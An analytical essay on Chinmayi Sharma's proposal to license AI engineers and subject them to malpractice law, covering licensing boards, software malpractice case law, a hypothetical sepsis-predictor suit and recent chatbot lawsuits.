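AI agents can make more changes than an engineer has time to review. Suppose they make 1,000 changes to a system in a week, three of which contain a serious flaw. An engineer who reads 100 of them, chosen at random, will miss all three about 73 percent of the time, even if she spots every flaw in what she reads. She can refuse to approve the system, which would slow the company down, as Sharma intends. If she signs anyway, the company can keep moving quickly, but she takes the blame. American engineers may normally seal only work that they prepared or supervised. A licensing board could adapt this rule by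 limiting how much one person may approve, or by requiring independent tests of whatever nobody has read.

AI also weakens an engineer's bargaining position. Sharma's plan protects engineers who refuse to cut corners, because anyone who replaced them would risk losing a licence too. A company that needs fifty licensed engineers has to worry about what most of them will accept, but if AI does most of the work and the company needs only two, it can look for two who are easy to persuade.

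### Would the profession protect the public or itself?

Sharma accepts that licensing's bad reputation is partly deserved. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Critics say licences keep competitors out and raise prices without improving quality.

Sharma replies that the critics generalise from horror stories and lack good evidence, but this dismisses them too quickly. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, and with better quality in only two of twelve. Her better reply is that even harsh critics accept licensing where customers cannot judge the service and bad work hurts other people. AI fits that description, which makes a licence worth considering but doesn't show that the benefits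 would outweigh the drawbacks.

Much would depend on who sits on the board. In the Fordham University interview *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, Sharma suggests barring members from practising while they serve, or giving half the seats to people from other fields. Her example of a profession guarding its territory, that nurse practitioners may not prescribe drugs, is inaccurate because every state lets them prescribe. But many states require a doctor's involvement, which still illustrates her point.

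She also counts on antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, was not immune from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise it. The board had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. But Sharma wants a federal board, and antitrust law probably would not apply to one. The Court held in 2004 that it does not apply to the US Postal Service, because the Postal Service is part of the federal government. Congress would therefore have to write the safeguards into the law that created the licensing board.

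Another common objection is that professions do not punish their own members. Sharma agrees that medical boards lack money and staff, and quotes a description of professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". Discipline would be harder still in AI, because people denied a loan by an algorithm rarely know who built it, whereas patients usually know which doctor treated them. Most useful complaints would therefore have to come from colleagues.

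Sharma's remedies are a proper budget, open proceedings and lay members who care about enforcement. She would also consider giving enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards. These are sensible, but they depend on the government, and she argued for a self-governing profession partly on the grounds that agencies lack expertise and give in to lobbying. Her answer to another risk has the same problem. She warns that doctors got state legislatures to write weak standards into law and cap damages, and she answers that the federal government can refuse to do this for AI engineers.

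### Are there any standards to enforce?

Some critics say that AI is too new to have standards. Sharma answers that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and that accountants had to adapt to cryptocurrency as it arrived. A profession can forbid the worst practices before it agrees on the best ones. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued at the Senate hearing that if the science is too immature for rules, then the companies raising this objection do not know how to make their products safe.

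Sharma is right that a licensing board could set standards for narrow systems without a complete theory of AI. For example, it could forbid engineers from testing a medical model on the scans used to train it. Standards for general-purpose models are harder to set because engineers do not agree on which tests would show that a model is safe. A board could require engineers to run tests and publish the results, but it would have little basis for setting a pass mark.

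One objection is that licensing would slow innovation. In the Fordham University interview, Sharma distinguishes discovery from commercialisation and says she is content for fewer products to reach the market as long as research stays free. This answer works well for the scan readers and hiring tools she criticises, but less well for the most advanced models, because a laboratory can do serious harm before it sells anything. Requiring a licence for dangerous research would make the public safer, but Sharma could then no longer say that licensing keeps research free.

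### Work abroad and private models

Commenters on Schneier on Security raised two problems that are harder to fix. One warned that companies would move the work to countries that don't require a licence. Another pointed out that anybody can download a model, or build one at home and share it directly with others.

The government can partly solve the first problem at the point of sale. A foreign firm may design a hotel for Kansas City, but a locally licensed engineer has to approve the plans. Congress could likewise require a licensed engineer's approval for any AI product sold in the United States, wherever its makers work. The engineer would need real access to the foreign company's data and tests for the approval to mean anything.

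A rule on sales would do nothing about a free model on a foreign website or a private one on somebody's computer. Sharma prefers a federal licence to fifty state ones because AI crosses state borders, but it crosses national borders just as easily. Licensing would still have some use, just as licensing doctors is useful even though quacks exist. But a single model can spread to millions of computers, far more than the number of patients one quack can treat.

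Adrian Gropper, another commenter, suggested licensing the people who *use* AI on behalf of clients, much as doctors answer for how they use drugs that companies make. These people work where their clients are, and many already hold a licence. His proposal would cover AI that reads scans in a hospital, wherever it was made, but not a chatbot that people use at home without a professional.

### America has tried licensing software engineers

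Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. The professional bodies behind the exam included the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and two arms of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' association, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, the national council that runs American engineering exams, announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019. By the time of the announcement, it had held the exam five times, for a total of only 81 candidates, and 19 people had registered for the April 2018 sitting. The council reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row.

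The low numbers show that neither engineers nor employers saw much value in the licence when they had a choice. But almost nobody needed it to get a job in software, so the low numbers are not evidence that a compulsory licence would fail. Sharma's licence would have plenty of candidates only because the law would force them to apply.

Around 2000 the ACM opposed licensing software engineers, saying it was premature and would not make software more reliable. It worried that an exam can test what a person knows without showing that their software will be safe. Sharma's plan partly addresses this, because her board would also write standards and punish people who broke them.

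Existing engineering licences also cover fewer engineers than Sharma implies when she writes that "every other form of engineering, from civil to electrical" follows the model she proposes. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, so an electrical engineer who designs phones usually needs no licence. Most AI engineers also work on their employer's own products, and her proposal would go well beyond what America requires of most other engineers.

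### How people have received the proposal

Sharma told Fordham University that some people love the paper and some hate it, and that her goal was to provoke. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, in March 2024 that he had "mixed feelings". He could see the appeal, but licensing had never seemed feasible to him and he was not sure it was feasible now.

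Harris came closer to an endorsement at the Senate hearing on 17 September 2024. When Senator John Kennedy asked what good licensing would do, Harris said that doctors and lawyers who break their profession's code can lose the right to practise, and that he saw no reason to treat technology differently. Kennedy then asked about enforcement, and Harris said there were "multiple interesting proposals" and named Sharma's work on malpractice for AI engineers. He endorsed licensing in general but only mentioned her proposal, which reached the Senate through his testimony and not as a bill. The framework he praised, from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, would license companies. Sharma thanks both Schneier and Harris in her article's first footnote for their help with it.

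Others have discussed the proposal without adopting it. Hendrix (2024) interviewed Sharma about it in *A Hippocratic Oath for AI?*. The Engineering Matters podcast episode *What Can AI Engineers Learn From Medical Professionals?* featured her alongside Peter Bannister, who described what the IET, a British engineering institution, is doing to professionalise AI. Fordham Law News' *Prof. Chinmayi Sharma Shares Her Proposal for a 'Hippocratic Oath for AI'* (2025) dates the episode to 13 February 2025. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that AI engineering is ready for a professional standard of care.

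Others have proposed oaths of their own. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) suggests a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, had the idea at her son's white coat ceremony, where new medical students recite their oath. She does not mention Sharma or propose a licence. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* is a public draft of another pledge, which begins from the dignity of every human person.

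One of the promises Suskind would have engineers make is "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." Taken literally, this would rule out publishing any model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Engineers would have to decide for themselves whether they had broken the promise, whereas Sharma would have a board decide, and it could take away their licences.

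## Malpractice suits and the engineer's duty to the public

Taking away a licence punishes an engineer but pays nothing to the person the product hurt. For compensation, Sharma turns to malpractice suits, where expert witnesses tell the court what competent members of the profession do, a standard lawyers call customary care.

In an ordinary negligence case, following industry custom is only evidence of reasonable care. In 1928 two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Working radios would have picked up the storm warnings, but most tug companies did not supply radios. A federal appeals court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Bryan Choi's *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a home inspector, who can follow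 the industry's checklist and still lose if the jury thinks the checklist is poor. A surgeon who followed the profession's customs would normally win even if the jury disapproved of them.

Professional custom can include minority views. Some engineers might hold, for example, that a chatbot should only quote identifiable sources word for word. Sharma says following this view would not be malpractice as long as responsible experts supported it. Professionals also can't use a contract to escape malpractice claims, and applying that rule to software would be a big change.

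In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) argues that malpractice can be stricter or more lenient than ordinary negligence, because a profession may expect more or less of its members than a jury would. Choi calls the common assumption that malpractice is stricter a fallacy.

### Why courts reject computer malpractice

The leading case is the District of New Jersey's *Hosp. Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hosp* (1992). A hospital complained that a supplier's financial computer system had never worked as promised, and one of its claims was for "computer malpractice". The court had to predict how New York's courts would rule, and it quoted their definition of a profession, which includes long formal training, a licence, a demanding code of ethics, discipline, and a duty to put social responsibility before money. Computer consultants did not meet that definition, so the court dismissed the malpractice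 claim, though part of the contract claim survived.

The hospital had found only one decision in its favour, from an Indiana appeals court. The New York Appellate Division later took the same position as the federal court in *Rosenblatt & Co. v. Davidge Data Systems Corp*. Tobey writes in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* that American courts have "almost universally rejected" software malpractice claims.

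Sharma concludes that courts will not apply customary care to AI engineers until the law requires the engineers to hold a licence and follow binding standards. Malpractice suits therefore depend on licensing, though ordinary negligence suits do not.

Choi thinks the courts' checklist is a mistake. In Communications of the ACM, he traces it to early sociologists who were trying to explain what set "gentlemanly" occupations apart. He also notes that doctors had little formal education when courts first applied malpractice law to medicine. He may well be right about the history, but a judge today would probably still consider whether an occupation requires a licence.

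Courts might not treat AI engineering as a profession even if it required a licence. Many occupations have acquired training requirements and ethics codes without courts recognising them as professions. Injury law is also mostly state law, so each state's courts could decide for themselves whether a federal licence is enough. Congress could avoid the problem by writing a right to sue into the licensing law.

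### Care for clients, care for outsiders, and loyalty

A lawyer who draws up a will owes her client competent work. She may also owe it to the client's daughter, who will lose her inheritance if the will is invalid. She also owes the client loyalty, or fiduciary duty, so she must not secretly help his business rival, even if she drafts the will well.

Sharma builds on the duty of care to outsiders like the daughter. In the Fordham interview she says that Enron's accountants should have cared about the investors who relied on their reports as well as about Enron.

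Jack Balkin would treat companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", and Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards would require such companies to be loyal to those people. Sharma calls her plan consistent with this work but says it goes further, because it would create institutions to define and enforce a duty. She does not argue that engineers are fiduciaries of the public, which would be hard to argue because the public's interests conflict. For example, an engineer building a lending model can take care not to harm either borrowers or the bank's depositors, but cannot put both groups first.

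Courts were slow to protect people who had no contract with the professional or company that harmed them. In 1879 the Supreme Court refused to let a bank sue a lawyer who had wrongly certified that a borrower owned some land, because the bank was not the lawyer's client. Sharma treats *MacPherson v. Buick* as a turning point. It held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care even though he had bought his car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick.

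Later cases extended the idea to financial loss. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), the California Supreme Court let a man who had lost most of his brother's estate sue the notary who botched the will. In *Rusch Factors v. Levin* (1968), a federal court let a lender sue an accountant who had certified an insolvent borrower's accounts.

Sharma's claim that courts eventually dropped the need for a contract "entirely" is roughly true of physical injuries but not of financial losses. Benjamin Cardozo, the judge who wrote *MacPherson*, refused in 1931 to let a lender sue accountants for carelessness, because he feared they would owe unlimited sums to unlimited numbers of people. New York still requires something close to a direct relationship between the accountant and the person suing. Even *Rusch Factors* covered only lenders whose reliance the accountant had actually foreseen.

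A 2014 California case that Sharma cites on a different point is a better precedent for her. The court held that architects hired by a developer also owed a duty of care to the future owners of the flats, which overheated. An AI engineer is in a similar position. Still, in many states a patient injured by a medical model would have a much better chance of winning a suit than someone wrongly denied a loan by a lending model.

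### The untested sepsis predictor

Patients already sue over medical software. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* (Kusterbeck, 2024) reports on a study of 51 malpractice cases in which plaintiffs blamed AI or other software for an injury.

Ana, a licensed engineer, gives final approval to a program that warns nurses when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In tests at large city hospitals, the program caught 80 of every 100 cases. A small rural hospital buys it, but nobody tested it on that hospital's records. Nurses there take fewer measurements, and the program catches only 35 of every 100 cases. It misses one man's sepsis, and he gets antibiotics six hours late and dies.

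| | Ordinary negligence | Malpractice | Professional tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | To people the product could foreseeably injure | The same people, but as a professional | To follow the profession's rules |
| Breach | The jury decides whether skipping the local test was reasonable | Experts testify whether competent engineers run such a test | The board decides whether Ana broke a rule or fell below the standard |
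| Causation | The family must show that the test would probably have saved him | The same | No proof needed |
| Outcome if Ana loses | Compensation | Compensation | A fine, retraining, or loss of the licence |

Suppose the local test would have cost $20,000. A jury in a negligence case could easily find it careless to skip the test, even if every company skips it. Under malpractice law's customary-care standard, the family would lose if competent engineers generally skip the test, and probably also if a respectable minority does. So until the profession has a rule on local testing, malpractice law would make this case harder for the family to win. If the board required local tests, the family could easily prove breach, and the board could discipline Ana before anyone died.

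Causation is hard to prove in either kind of suit. Suppose prompt antibiotics save 80 of 100 such patients and late ones save 60. Of 100 patients treated late, 40 die, and 20 of those would have died anyway. The chance that the delay killed this man is therefore

(0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 50 percent

and the family normally has to show more than 50.

The real figure is lower, because a properly adjusted program might have missed him too. If adjusting the program would have raised its catch rate from 35 to 80 patients in 100, it would have caught 45 of the 65 it now misses, or 69 percent. Multiplying the earlier figure by 69 percent gives about 35 percent, so the family would lose even if Ana admitted that she should have run the test.

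Some states soften this rule in medical malpractice cases by awarding part of the damages when a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of survival. If courts extended this approach to engineers, malpractice claims would have an advantage over ordinary negligence claims.

### Would malpractice get past the usual obstacles?

Sharma lists several obstacles that cause suits against AI companies to fail, and says that malpractice claims against engineers would avoid these obstacles. But a malpractice suit is still an injury suit, so most of them would remain.

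One obstacle to malpractice suits is standing, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete harm. In a 2021 case that Sharma cites, the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to someone else seek damages for this. The others would still have lacked standing if they had sued for malpractice. State courts need not follow the federal rule, but they usually require an injury too. A tribunal could have disciplined an engineer for errors in all 8,185 files, though it could not have compensated anybody.

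Sharma makes a better point about causation. If professional standards made engineers record their decisions, as doctors keep notes, injured people could more easily find out what went wrong. Those records would help in any kind of lawsuit, but they would not resolve the sepsis family's uncertainty about whether the man would have lived, a question that only the tribunal avoids.

Section 230, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. It overrides conflicting state law, so a state malpractice claim would not be exempt. The law probably wouldn't protect the sepsis predictor's maker, because the company's own software produces the predictions. It matters more for a chatbot that repeats text from other websites. A tribunal would be less likely to conflict with Section 230 if it punished poor testing rather than publication, and Congress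 could expressly exempt the tribunal from the law.

Sharma partly concedes the point when she says these barriers weaken proposals that rely on customary care without further reform. Her claim is much more convincing for the tribunal than for the lawsuit.

### The chatbot cases of 2025 and 2026

Since she wrote, courts have been more open to AI injury suits than her account suggests. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge was not prepared to accept so early in the case the company's argument that the chatbots' words were protected speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and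 several others, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release a model sooner. Sharma wants engineers to be able to refuse this kind of decision. The parents also sued unnamed employees, which shows that individual staff can be sued even without licensing.

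None of these families needed a malpractice claim to get into court. But their cases involve deaths, and Sharma predicted that the most egregious cases would get through. People with less visible injuries may do better under other laws. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in California let older job applicants pursue a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates.

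Another ruling from that month partly supports her argument. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for libel after ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Future plaintiffs could cite a written professional standard as such evidence, though it would also protect a company that had met it.

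The free-speech argument in Garcia's case could also create legal problems for a tribunal. A federal licensing board would be part of the government, and the Supreme Court held in 2018 that speech does not lose its protection just because a professional says it. Rules about testing would be easier to defend than rules about what a chatbot may say.

### Choi's alternative

Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, argued that courts should apply malpractice law to software developers. He would use it where bad outcomes are inevitable, the science is too uncertain for experts to agree, and society cannot do without the work. Doctors meet all three conditions. Plumbers fail the second because they largely agree on how to do the job, and tiger keepers fail the third because society can manage without them. He thinks software developers qualify because any complex program has faults that careful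 testing will miss. He would not wait for licences or for a better code of ethics, which he expects malpractice law to produce.

Choi is less sure about AI. Engineers who train models mostly use existing software and adjust a limited number of settings, and they can measure a model's errors on data it has not seen. He thinks these engineers may come to agree on standards, and juries could then apply ordinary negligence.

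He also wrote in 2024 that society did not yet depend on AI. He compared it to early aviation, when the law made operators pay for crashes even if they had been careful, and he would apply the same strict liability to AI for now. A reviewer in Jotwell, where law professors recommend each other's work, agrees. Under strict liability, the sepsis patient's family would not have to argue about local testing but would still have to prove causation.

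Sharma gets Choi's argument partly wrong. She says he is sceptical because AI is a young field without agreed standards, and she replies that these are "the very reasons for professionalization", which would force the field to mature. But Choi sees disagreement among experts as a reason to use malpractice law, because a jury then has no objective standard to apply. If Sharma's board wrote precise rules that every engineer accepted, he would see less need for a customary care standard.

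Choi's claim that society can do without AI is less convincing now that far more people and businesses rely on it. But he also asks why the law should trust AI engineers to govern themselves when many leaders of the field say that self-governance cannot work, and Sharma's reply does not address this. She could answer that those leaders distrust companies racing one another, and that a compulsory licence would change the engineers' incentives.

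### Weak customs, employers and insurance

A standard of customary care can protect an industry's bad habits, because juries bound by custom can't reject it for being too low. Sharma would answer that the board can raise the standard, but this works only if the board is willing. Congress could let juries reject a custom that ignores a cheap and obvious precaution. Courts have occasionally done so even in medicine, where in 1974 Washington's highest court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

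That safeguard would weaken the protection Sharma offers engineers in return for accepting liability. She expects lawsuits to surge once the public turns against AI, and she thinks customary care would protect careful engineers from hostile juries. She cites a 2006 study in which David Studdert and colleagues reviewed 1,452 medical malpractice claims. About 72 percent of claims involving no medical error ended without payment, while 73 percent of claims for injuries caused by error were paid. Malpractice litigation therefore sorted claims fairly well, but about a quarter of claimants injured by errors received nothing. The system was also expensive, with administrative costs equal to 54 percent of the compensation paid.

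Another objection is that AI engineers are employees and have no clients of their own. The architects' case suggests that courts can handle this. A more serious worry is that engineers will be blamed for the results of deadlines their company set. Employers generally have to pay for harm their staff negligently cause at work, so Ana's company would usually be liable along with her. But an executive who told her to skip the test would have no licence to lose.

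The company could also benefit from customary care. If Ana had followed a weak custom, she would not have committed malpractice, and the company would not have to pay for her conduct. The family would then need a products liability claim about the predictor itself. In the Fordham interview, Sharma says such claims are hard to win because the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The family could at least offer the same program, adjusted for the rural hospital, as that alternative. Any licensing law should therefore state that malpractice suits add to products liability and do not replace it.

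Sharma expects employers to buy malpractice insurance for their engineers, as hospitals do for doctors. Injured people would then have somebody who can pay them, and managers would have a reason not to demand risky work. She also suggests that the threat of liability could lead AI companies to adopt habits similar to the meetings hospitals hold to review patients' deaths.

But individual insurance suits doctors better than it suits AI engineers, because a doctor's mistake usually harms one patient at a time. Doctors' policies commonly pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If Ana had such a policy and her predictor led to a $1 million award at each of 100 hospitals in one year, the policy would cover 3 percent of the total, and the families would depend on the company for the rest.
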